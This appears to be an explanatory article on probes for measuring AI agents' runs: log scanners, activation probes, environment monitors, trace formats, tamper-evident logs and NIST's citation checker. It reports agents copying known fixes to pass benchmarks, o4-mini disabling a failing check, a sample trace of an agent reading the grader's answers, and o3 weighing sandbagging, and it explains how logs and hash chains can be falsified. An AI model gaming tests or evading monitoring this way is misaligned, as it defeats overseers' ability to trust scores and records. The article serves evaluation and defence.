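# Evaluation probes for AI agents: measuring what an agent does while it works

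## What an evaluation probe is and what it can measure

An evaluation probe is a measuring tool that an evaluator attaches to an AI agent's run, either while the agent works or after it has finished. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and using the results to continue. A run is one attempt at one task. Most tests of agents only grade the end of the run as a pass or a fail. A probe instead measures whether the agent's claims match its sources, which commands it issued, what happened inside the model, or what changed on the machines it touched. The name comes from *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a 2026 project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that checks the citations in agents' reports, but the practice is wider than that project.

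### One run and its parts

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to repair a security hole in bluemonday, a software library that strips dangerous code out of web pages. A faulty comparison of HTML tag names had opened the hole in one version. The bug description hinted that something that used to work had broken, so the agent searched the project's version history for an older repair before changing any code. It found one with exactly the change it needed, copied it almost line for line, and mentioned "the fix pattern used before" in its closing message.

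The *model* wrote all the text in that run, including the requests to search and to edit, and the *tools* carried out those requests. The *scaffold* around the model consisted of the prompts, the tool definitions and the control loop, which feeds each result back to the model until the model submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The *harness*, the software that hosts the test, prepares an isolated copy of the project, records the run and passes the submission to the *grader*, which for coding tasks is usually a set of automatic tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the parts in much the same way, but usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the scaffold and model together.

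The harness normally deletes the project's history before the agent starts. This run used a variant that kept the history; otherwise, the agent would have had nothing to copy.

### What a pass or fail mark leaves out

Tests of the repaired code cannot distinguish a copied fix from one that the agent worked out for itself, so copying can raise an agent's score. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from the history of software projects, 731 of them in its public part. Its public containers also held later versions of the projects, in which developers had already fixed each problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared these containers with cleaned ones. Without the later versions, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, while GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each lost between 3 and 4 points.

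In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain also blocked most of the web. An auditing model read 731 runs of the newer Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed, and classed 63% of the successful ones as retrieved rather than derived. With the history and most of the web blocked, the score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the passes were copied, about 55 of the 87 points came from copying, yet the score fell by only 14 points. So the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying, unless some leaks stayed open (Jain calls the network block a best effort). A copied pass is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the model could have solved the task itself.

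The size of the effect also depends on the setup. For Opus 4.6, Jain found a loss of under 1 point, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found a loss of nearly 7 points on the same benchmark. Jain notes that the wording of the prompt changes how often models go looking for the answer.

Agents can also pass tests without solving the task in ways other than copying. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, found a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. It disabled the check instead, and the tests passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some tests are so lax that incomplete fixes pass, while others reject correct work because they require details that the task description never mentions.

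A failure, likewise, may have little to do with the model. On InterCode, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw in the logs that the agent kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which simulates an airline help desk. Removing those tasks raised the average share that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise comes from how the tasks were selected, because the search for faulty ones began with those that nearly every agent failed, but the researchers did check each task by hand. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that about 27% of trials on the benchmark Terminal-Bench ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashed containers or interrupted connections,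 so an evaluator who counts those trials as failures is measuring the infrastructure rather than the agent.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent fixes a bug matters because a benchmark exists to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that would vanish after a small change of environment is a poor predictor. That seems right, but it makes the verdict on any one run depend on what the score is supposed to measure. The agent that searched bluemonday's history was not misbehaving, since a human developer with the same task would have done the same. Its pass is valid if the evaluator wants to know how well the agent maintains a project with its history available, but it is no evidence that the agent can repair a bug that nobody has repaired before.

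### Four kinds of probe

The most useful distinction between probes is what they read. Some read *the agent's claims* and compare them with sources. Each of NIST's probes, for example, is a judge (a language model that grades text against a written rubric) that checks whether a cited passage supports the sentence citing it. Such a probe would find nothing wrong with the bluemonday run, because the agent's remark about an earlier fix was true and the probe can't detect what an agent leaves out.

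A *log scanner* searches the record of the run for a defined behaviour. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods into rules, statistics, models and combinations. A rule might flag every run that contains the command for displaying an old version of the code. This takes little compute and would catch the bluemonday run, but it would also flag many runs in which an agent looked at the history for ordinary reasons and copied nothing. A judge that reads the whole log can take the context into account, but it takes more compute and makes errors of its own.

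An *activation probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations rather than text. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. The probe takes such a list, h, and computes a probability, typically p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest answers. To detect copying, they would first need runs already labelled as copied or derived.

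The *environment monitor* sits outside the agent and records effects such as changed files, network traffic and database entries. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing that it has booked a flight. The booking is real only if the airline's database contains the reservation. A monitor can record an effect correctly without showing what caused it. In one security test, the agent had to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, and the scoring system watched the server throughout. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The monitor correctly recorded that the server was down, and the task counted as solved. CAISI found out that the agent had never used the flaw only by scanning the log.

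### Two instruments with one name

In machine learning, "probe" has meant a classifier trained on a model's activations since at least the mid-2010s, and much of the research literature still uses the word alone that way. In 2026, NIST adopted the word for judges inserted into an agent's workflow. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), the slides of an April webinar, calls them "measurement probes", and by May the project page called them "evaluation probes".

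The two kinds of probe have little in common. An activation probe needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a commercial model usually lack, and it returns a number without a reason. A NIST probe needs only the text, the sources and a rubric, and it returns a verdict with a written rationale that a person can check against the source. The judge in a NIST probe can misread a passage or apply its rubric loosely, while the classifier in an activation probe may have learned to rely on an incidental feature of its training examples, such as their topic. The accuracy of one kind therefore can't be inferred from the accuracy of the other.

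### Capability, elicitation and the measured score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". These conditions matter a lot, and for an agent they include the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and even the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

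*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, tool access, choosing the best of several attempts, and scaffolds in which several copies of the model criticise one another. The *measured score* is the result under whatever elicitation the evaluator used.

Let p(m, s) be the rate at which model m succeeds at a task in setup s, where the setup covers scaffold, tools, budget and any extra training. A test in setup s₀ estimates p(m, s₀). Someone worried about misuse wants to know the highest value of p(m, s) over all setups a determined user could realistically build. That maximum is at least p(m, s₀), and the difference between the two is the *elicitation gap*.

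An honest success in one setup is therefore enough to show that the agent can do the task, while a failure shows only that it did not do the task in that setup. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration.

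A success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, and a single success in a hundred tries may be luck. Failures can be evidence of inability. Inability becomes the more likely explanation when several teams have tried hard with varied setups and the logs show errors in the model's reasoning rather than setup problems such as a missing package. But when a strong current model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first.

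All of this assumes that the model is trying. If it is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test, its failure does not show inability, however much effort the evaluator spends. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also behave exactly like a weaker model. Pushing the model harder does not help in that case, but a more discerning evaluator can. The choice of probe therefore matters, because a probe that measures something other than the model's answers may detect differences that the answers hide.

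### How often a probe is right

Probes make mistakes, and three rates measure how often. *Precision* is the share of a probe's flags that are correct. *Recall* is the share of cases with the target behavior that the probe flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without that behavior that the probe flags.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a scanner flags 40 runs, 16 of them correctly. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 24 out of 980, or about 2.4%, but its precision is 16 out of 40, or 40%, so most of the runs it flags involve no cheating. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as the behaviour becomes rarer. A low false positive rate quoted alone can therefore make a probe look much more reliable than it is.

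Which error matters more depends on what the probe is used for. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and a person can check every flag, so the evaluator should mainly avoid misses. An evaluator estimating how much a behaviour changes an agent's chance of success has to keep both kinds of error small, or the estimate will be biased.

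### During the run or afterwards

A probe that works during the run can change the result. NIST's slides describe feedback that an agent can use to correct its report before finishing it, and they list letting the agent act on that feedback as a next step. This may well produce better reports, but the score then reflects the agent and the probe together. If the same judge also grades the final version, a good mark means less than one from a new judge, because the agent has already adjusted its text to the first judge's feedback. A probe can also watch a run without feeding anything back, as the monitor on the crashed server did. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and it still allows someone to stop the run.

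A probe that an evaluator applies after a run cannot prevent anything, but it can examine the same run repeatedly. CAISI found its cases of cheating in old logs that it had collected for other purposes, so it needed no new runs. It improved the scanner as it went and had people confirm each successful cheat. However, a later probe can use only what was recorded. If the harness did not save a tool's output or the agent's full instructions, the probe cannot recover them.

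## How an agent's run is recorded

The design of the record limits every later probe.

### The three layers of a log

Kirgis and colleagues divide a complete log into inputs, execution and outputs. The *inputs* are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the scaffold's configuration (tools, planning modules, stop conditions) and any system prompt (standing instructions that precede the task). The benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of this, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the model received. *Execution* is the loop of completions (the text the model produces at each step, often with its reasoning), tool calls, tool results and error messages. It can run from a few calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with helper agents working in parallel. The *outputs* are the submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want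 the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision because graders also make mistakes.

Few questions need all three layers.

| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Did the agent take capable steps before it failed? | Execution |
| Did it cheat? | Execution and the full instructions |
| Do agents that write their own tests succeed more often? | Execution and the result of every task |
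| Was a failure the grader's fault? | All three layers |

The second row matters most for the probes in this field. The log of the bluemonday run shows the agent searching the project's history, but a reader needs the instructions to tell whether that broke a rule. Kirgis and colleagues needed the records in the last row, not just scores, to find the faulty airline tasks. They gave their judges the full prompt, the log, the submission and the reference answer, withheld the score, and asked whether the submission should have passed.

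### Traces and spans

An agent's run can be recorded with the same method engineers use to follow one request through the many programs of a large web service. A *trace* is the record of one run, arranged as a tree of *spans*. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and has a name, a start and end time, and further details called attributes. It also has its own identifier, the trace's identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that started it. The *root* span has no parent and usually covers the entire run.

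When one agent starts another, perhaps on a different machine, it passes on the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The second agent's work is then recorded with that span as its parent, so the work of both agents forms one tree. If the software fails to pass on the identifiers, the second agent's work becomes a separate trace, and a scanner that reads one trace at a time will not connect the two traces.

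In this invented run, an agent called "writer" has to find the year a bridge opened and hands the question to a second agent called "checker". All five spans have the same trace identifier.

| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | `invoke_agent writer` | 0.0–41.0 | task: find the opening year |
| b2 | a1 | `chat model-x` | 0.2–6.1 | output: asks checker for the year |
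| c3 | a1 | `invoke_agent checker` | 6.3–30.8 | none |
| d4 | c3 | `execute_tool read_file` | 9.0–9.1 | path: /grader/answers.txt |
| e5 | a1 | `chat model-x` | 31.0–40.8 | output: "The bridge opened in 1932." |

Span d4 is the suspicious one because it records an agent opening the grader's answer file. Its parent is c3, so the checker opened it. Without the parent column, a reader could not tell which of the two agents did. The trace doesn't show whether the writer knew where the year came from, because c3 has no record of what the checker returned. The trace is also missing at least one model call, which the checker must have made before second 9 to request the file. The omission is unmarked, so only a reader who knows how agents work would notice it.

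### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The span names in the table follow the draft conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the span for a model call after the operation and the model. Its companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, requires every agent span to record the operation and the provider, along with the names of the model and the agent where these are available. It recommends recording token counts and sampling settings. Messages and system instructions are recorded only if someone turns that option on.

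By default, a trace shows the structure, timing and cost of a run but none of its text. The developer Holloran (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that the same setting controls whether the arguments of tool calls are recorded. Under the default, span d4 would show that the checker read a file in a tenth of a second but would omit the file's path, so a rule that looks for forbidden paths would miss the read. Holloran gives good reasons for the default: prompts contain personal data, they exceed the size limits of many storage systems, and a tracing vendor probably guards its data less strictly than a company guards its own database. Those reasons suit a company that monitors a live service, but an evaluator who wants to run probes on the log has to change the setting before the first run.

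The conventions are also unstable. On 4 December 2026 all of them still had "Development" status, which means names can change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the provider. OpenTelemetry advises that existing recording software keep its old names by default, so two logs from the same week can use different names for the same thing. A scanner that searches for one name will skip the other without warning.

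OpenAI and Anthropic both report a count of input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), but OpenAI's count includes tokens cached from earlier calls and Anthropic's does not. Holloran warns that copying both figures into the same field makes a heavily cached Anthropic call look almost free. That error would also distort a comparison of agents on equal token budgets.

Even so, the format is spreading. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added an export of such traces to its developer platform in October 2026. Writing the recording code for each new agent framework takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write that code and engineers review it.

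### Inspect's log format

Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has nearly the opposite defaults, because its users want to study the text. It writes a log for every evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log starts with the task, the model, the scaffold's steps and settings, and the overall results, then lists each attempt with its input, output, target answer and score.

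The execution layer is a sequence of events, each defined in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*. A model event contains the full list of messages sent to the model, the available tools, the output and any error. A tool event contains the function, its arguments and its result. Other events record commands and file operations in the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works), decisions to approve or reject a tool call, limits that stopped the run, and scores. Span markers with parent identifiers group the events into a tree. If Inspect had recorded the invented run, span d4 would include the path and the returned text.

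Inspect cuts the input and output of sandbox events to 100 lines. It keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed, unless the user asks for all of them. When someone corrects a score through Inspect's own functions, the log keeps the old value, along with the editor's name and reason. This history helps honest colleagues, but someone with write access can still change the file by other means.

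Recording software also has bugs, and UK AISI is unusually open about its own in its *Changelog* (2026). In October 2026 alone, it fixed one bug that let an agent's commands bypass the recording and another that changed logged messages whenever an agent later edited them in its own memory. Until 21 October, Inspect did not record certain tool calls by outside agents as tool events. In each case the log differed from the run, though nobody had falsified it. Other harnesses probably have similar bugs, so an evaluator who reuses old logs needs to know which version of the software wrote them.

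### Monitors outside the agent

Environment monitors work independently of the agent's log. A *network monitor* sits between the sandbox and the internet and records which addresses the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent. If the traffic is encrypted, the monitor can't record the content unless the evaluator routes the connection through a machine that decrypts it. A *file comparison* lists the differences between snapshots of the disk taken before and after the run. It shows changes the agent never mentioned, but it doesn't show which files the agent read or any file it created and then deleted. A *database comparison* does the same for records such as bookings or payments.

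A *planted marker* is a unique random string that the evaluator puts in a file the agent should not open. The evaluator then searches the agent's messages, submission and network traffic for the string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the agent could not have guessed it. The evaluator can also plant a fake password that no legitimate task requires and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If the marker turns up, the file's content reached the agent somehow. But an agent can read the file without repeating the string, so a missing marker doesn't prove that the file went unread. Each run should have a new marker, because the model may have learned an old one in training if it leaked onto the web.

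Outside evidence is hard to fake, but it often gives little detail about how the agent got to the result. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents repair software, then asked three language models to use various materials to identify which fault each agent had addressed. The models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code, and in 74% to 91% when they had the agent's log.

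Outside evidence may also fail to show what caused an effect, as with the crashed server. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's log contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail passes through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

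### Who writes the record

The mail gateway is valuable in Zhao's case because neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls the gateway. Most records of agents lack such a second source. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the software that drives the agent writes the record. Thirteen keep nothing resembling a protected log, and the other three keep a log that their own software can only add to.

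When only one program records a run, its log can be misleading by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding scaffold, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 logs they checked were misleading. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, and all of them appeared complete.

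Even careful readers can't reliably tell an altered log from a genuine one. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 logs, then asked models and people whether each log was genuine. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. The alterations were deliberately subtle, so clumsy ones would be easier to spot.

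The researchers detected alterations much better when the sandbox kept its own record of the messages between the scaffold and the model and of the processes that ran. A program compared this record with the log, counting items found only in the sandbox's record as omissions and items found only in the log as inventions. On runs with GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

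These were single artificial changes, and the researchers ran both the scaffold and the sandbox. An evaluator who ran both would be well protected against software faults, but an outsider would still have to trust the evaluator. The model provider's stored copies of the calls could help, because the evaluator does not control the provider. Dai and colleagues compared these copies with the ledger and found them identical byte for byte.

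Zhao gives a logical reason why no better method of reading the agent's log could replace the second writer. The log could be the same in two possible histories, even if in one of them the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. Any method that uses only the log gives the same verdict for both histories, so it can never soundly confirm that a person approved every email. Disproving the claim is easier because it takes only one authenticated email that is missing from a complete list of approvals. The incident reports discussed later include real cases of falsified records.

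### What a hash chain can and cannot expose

Many systems protect their logs with a *hash chain*. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, in such a way that even a small change to the text gives a different code and finding two texts with the same code should be infeasible. Each entry eᵢ in the log receives a code that also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The starting value h₀ is fixed. Suppose an agent lists a folder, reads the answer file and submits, and someone later changes the second entry to hide that the agent read the file. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

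| i | Entry when written | Stored hᵢ | Entry after the edit | Recomputed hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lists the folder | 7c1e | lists the folder | 7c1e |
| 2 | reads answers.txt | a94b | reads notes.txt | e207 |
| 3 | submits "1932" | 15d0 | submits "1932" | 6b3f |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds that the second and third codes no longer match the stored ones, although nobody touched the third entry. The editor could make the chain consistent again by overwriting the stored codes with e207 and 6b3f. To catch that, somebody else must hold a copy of the original last code, 15d0. The log of *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens the work of AI agents for biological risks, has this weakness in its current release, because the same administrators control the log and the program that checks it. Its designers also point out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.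 If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still verify, so the outside party should also keep the number of entries.

Now suppose the scaffold itself writes "reads notes.txt" when the agent reads answers.txt. The second code is e207 from the start, the third is 6b3f, and the outside party receives 6b3f as the last code. Every check succeeds because H takes the text of the entry as input, not the event itself. The chain proves only that nobody has changed the text since it was written.

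Dai and colleagues tried this with aider, another coding scaffold. They added a hash chain to its log, then made aider omit a model reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. According to Zhao, a log kept outside the scaffold revealed the omission or invention in every run.

### Storage, privacy and withheld reasoning

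At each step, the scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation so far, and a simple logger saves all of it every time. If each of n steps adds m tokens, the saved inputs add up to

m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1)/2

A run of 1,000 steps with 500 tokens each produces a conversation of half a million tokens, but a logger that saves the whole conversation again at every step stores about 250 million. Inspect now saves each repeated message once and compresses the file. UK AISI reports that this shrinks typical agent logs by a factor of ten, and logs of longer tasks by much more. Inspect's log files can still reach several gigabytes, which most evaluators can now afford to store, though they may not be able to afford to have a judge read everything.

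Keeping a full record is hard to reconcile with privacy because logs can contain customers' data, trade secrets and test questions that lose their value once they are public. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing names and giving independent evaluators controlled access, instead of keeping the logs secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an agent may take, can delete private content without breaking its hash chain. The chain covers a code computed from the content rather than the content itself, so after the operator erases old content, the chain can still be verified and still shows what the system decided. However, someone who suspects what a short entry contained, such as a phone number, may be able to confirm it by computing the codes of likely candidates, unless the code also depends on a secret key. Later probes also cannot read the erased content.

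Some of the model's text may be missing from the log. Several providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or an encrypted block that the scaffold can send back but not read. Since release 1.41, the OpenTelemetry conventions have included a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace can show that a model reasoned at length without containing the reasoning itself.

This loss matters because a model's intentions often appear in its reasoning before any action reflects them. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. Someone who saw only its answers could not tell that it had considered this. If a log contains only summaries, a scanner may find no such reasoning even when the full reasoning includes it. Outside evaluators can check only if the provider gives them access to the full reasoning.

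## NIST's working prototype: checking every citation an agent writes

A citation checker compares an agent's finished text with the sources, so it doesn't need the reasoning that providers withhold. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has built a prototype that does this for every citation in a report. Michael Majurski's *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes* came out on 26 March 2026. The laboratory presented the work in a webinar on 7 April and opened a project page on 1 May. NIST announced the webinar as a talk on "early research", and the software is a demonstration of the method, not a finished tool.

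### From a question to a cited report

The prototype is a small version of a *deep research* agent, which reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. The user supplies a research question and a fixed set of documents. The software then works in four stages:

1. A model checks every chunk (short passage) of every document for relevance to the question.
2. A model writes the report section by section, with numbered footnotes that point to the sources.
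3. After each section, three judges examine every citation in it, each with its own rubric.
4. The software stores each verdict, with the judge's reasons, in an audit trail next to the report.

Most software that answers questions from documents uses a search index to fetch the few chunks that seem to match best, so it can miss a passage that uses unexpected words. Checking every chunk avoids that error, but the work grows in proportion to the collection, so 5,000 chunks require 5,000 relevance checks for each question. The model can still dismiss a useful chunk, and the citation probes would not detect the omission because they check only the passages that the report cites.

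In the webinar, NIST showed part of a sample report on in-memory computing, which keeps a whole data set in fast memory instead of on disk. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the report from a computer science textbook. One sentence names four pillars of technology architecture (computer, memory, storage and network) and cites footnote 1. The faithfulness judge has to look up the passage cited in that footnote and decide whether it supports the list.

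NIST describes the pipeline as "programmatic", which suggests that ordinary code, rather than the model, sets the order of the stages. A fixed order makes it easy to run a probe at the right moment. An agent that chooses its own next step might change a section after the judges had checked it, and the evaluator would have to rerun the judges.

The audit trail covers less than the logs that harnesses keep. NIST's announcement defined traceability as the ability to reconstruct the reasoning, tool use and other evidence behind an agent's decision. The stored verdicts cover part of that evidence. They show which passage supports a sentence, but not why the model chose that passage over another. In *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI*, an April 2026 article for the contractor TCG, Buccigrossi writes that the audit file also records reasoning and tool use, but the code's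 official record mentions only the probe results.

### The three rubrics

*Faithfulness* concerns what NIST calls errors of commission, which are statements the report should not have made based on the cited source. The rubric requires that the source explicitly state or clearly imply the claim, and that the sentence not contradict the cited text. This probe should catch invented facts and footnotes that point to the wrong passage.

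*Completeness* means that the sentence captures the source's intent, keeps its degree of certainty, and preserves important trade-offs. In NIST's example, "suggests" must not become "proves". A writer who reports a drug's benefit but omits the side effects described in the same passage would fail, even if what they say about the benefit is accurate.

The name could mislead, because this probe does not check whether the report covers its subject. Mayfield and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for that in a paper for the information retrieval conference SIGIR. An evaluator lists the facts that any good report must contain, as questions and answers, and checks the report against them. Their framework assesses citations separately. Without such a list, a report could leave out the most important document in the collection and still pass all three of NIST's probes. NIST plans to add probes that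 measure the coverage of a whole section.

For *sufficiency*, the judge checks whether the source provides enough evidence for the whole claim, and whether the writer has drawn too broad a claim from a local finding. Some claims need more evidence than others. A catalogue is enough to show that a company sells a certain pump, but not that the pump lasts longer than competing pumps.

### An invented claim and its verdicts

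Suppose that a document in the collection contains this invented passage:

In a three-month trial at one hospital, pharmacists who used the checking software caught 30% more prescription errors but took twice as long over each prescription.

The agent writes: "Checking software helps pharmacists find prescription errors", with a footnote to the passage. The three judges might reach these verdicts:

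| Probe | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pass | The passage supports the statement, and nothing in the sentence contradicts it |
| Completeness | Fail | The sentence drops "suggests" and leaves out the doubled working time |
| Sufficiency | Fail | One short trial at one hospital cannot carry a general claim about such software |

A better sentence would be: "In a three-month trial at one hospital, prescription-checking software helped pharmacists catch 30% more errors but doubled the time they spent on each prescription." It should pass all three probes because it includes the extra time and doesn't go beyond what the trial found.

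The first verdict is debatable. A strict judge could fail the original sentence on faithfulness too, on the grounds that a passage which "suggests" something does not state it. NIST describes the three probes as mutually exclusive, but their rubrics seem to overlap where a writer overstates a finding. A single mistake may therefore produce two or three failures in the audit trail, and an evaluator who adds them up could overcount the errors.

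The verdicts also depend on how much of the source the judge is given. If the remark about working time were in the next chunk, a completeness judge given only the cited chunk would not detect the omission. The probe would also find nothing missing if the agent left out a second document in the collection that reported a larger trial in which the software made no difference, because the probe checks for cherry-picking only within the cited source.

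Sentences that rest on several sources have the opposite problem. The claim "Agency A spends more than agency B" may need two documents, one for each agency's budget. NIST has the faithfulness judge compare every citation with its source passage. If the judge sees only one passage at a time, both citations could fail even though the two passages together support the sentence.

### A verifier borrowed from training

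NIST took the idea of an automatic verifier from the way developers train language models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, each answer earns a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For chatbots, the rewards came from human ratings, which NIST calls subjective and expensive. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the answer instead. In the simplest version, the reward for answer y to question x is

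r(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it does not

and training adjusts the model to raise the average of r. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can compare the model's final number with the known answer. For a programming problem, it can run tests.

NIST uses the verifier to check a finished model's work rather than in training. Here x is the cited passage and y is the sentence that cites it. The prototype records the verdict in the audit trail without changing the model.

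The comparison holds only up to a point. NIST describes the verifiers used in training as objective and scalable, which is fair for a program that compares two numbers. NIST's probes have to judge questions such as whether one hospital trial is enough to support a certain sentence. They are scalable, since they can check thousands of citations without a human reader, but someone would have to compare their verdicts with those of careful people to show that they are objective.

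NIST also calls the probes "adversarial verifiers", but under the current rubrics a judge mostly compares a sentence with a passage. NIST's planned extensions include a more adversarial probe that would use the evidence at hand to look for weaknesses in a claim.

### Why the documents are fixed

An agent that searches the open web may miss the right page, rely on a bad one, or cite a page that changes before anyone checks it. NIST removed these complications by giving its agent a closed collection of documents. Evaluators can then give two models the same material, so differences between their reports come from how the models select and use it. Another evaluator can repeat the test later with the same documents. NIST expects the same pipeline to work for cybersecurity standards, legal documents and scientific literature.

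However, the test leaves out much of what a deep research agent has to do. A good score does not show that the agent can find sources or tell reliable websites from unreliable ones, because the people who assembled the collection already did both.

With a fixed collection, the verdicts also show only whether the documents support a claim, not whether it is true. In NIST's slides, the source documents "define universe of correct answers". Buccigrossi goes further, describing the collection as "absolute ground truth" and treating any claim without explicit support in it as an error. This works as a scoring rule, but if a medical guideline in the collection is out of date, an agent that repeats its advice accurately will pass. An agent that adds the correct current dose from its training will fail, at least if it cites the old guideline for it.

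How much this matters depends on the question. If a user asks what a security standard requires, the standard's text determines the answer, so citing it faithfully is nearly the same as being correct. But documents about whether a treatment works are only evidence. They may all be wrong or share the same bias, and NIST's probes can't compensate for a poor choice of documents.

The probes also can't show where the agent got its information. An agent may write a fact its model learned in training and only then look for a passage to cite. If the passage supports the sentence, the sentence passes the faithfulness probe. This is harmless for a reader who only wants to check the claim, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent used the documents needs a different test, such as changing a fact in the source and seeing whether the report changes with it.

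### Claims without citations, and actions

NIST says on one slide that the probes isolate "every claim the AI makes", but in its detailed description of the faithfulness probe, it says only that the probe judges every numbered citation. On its project page, NIST also describes a check of every citation. Such a check would miss a factual sentence that has no citation.

A sentence in the sample report makes factual claims without a footnote, although the sentences before and after it have footnotes. The claims are that modern implementations must fit large data structures in the memory of a cluster, place them well across the machines, and connect them with fast links. These claims may well be correct, but a probe that starts from footnotes would not check them.

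Other agents sometimes drop or change citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines deep research systems in which an *orchestrator*, or coordinating agent, works from the notes of several researcher agents. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another, the final text cited a survey of central banks where the researcher had cited a different World Bank document. NIST's faithfulness probe could catch the changed citation if the new source did not support the claim, but it could not catch the dropped one. These cases come from other systems, so they don't show how often NIST's prototype makes the same mistakes.

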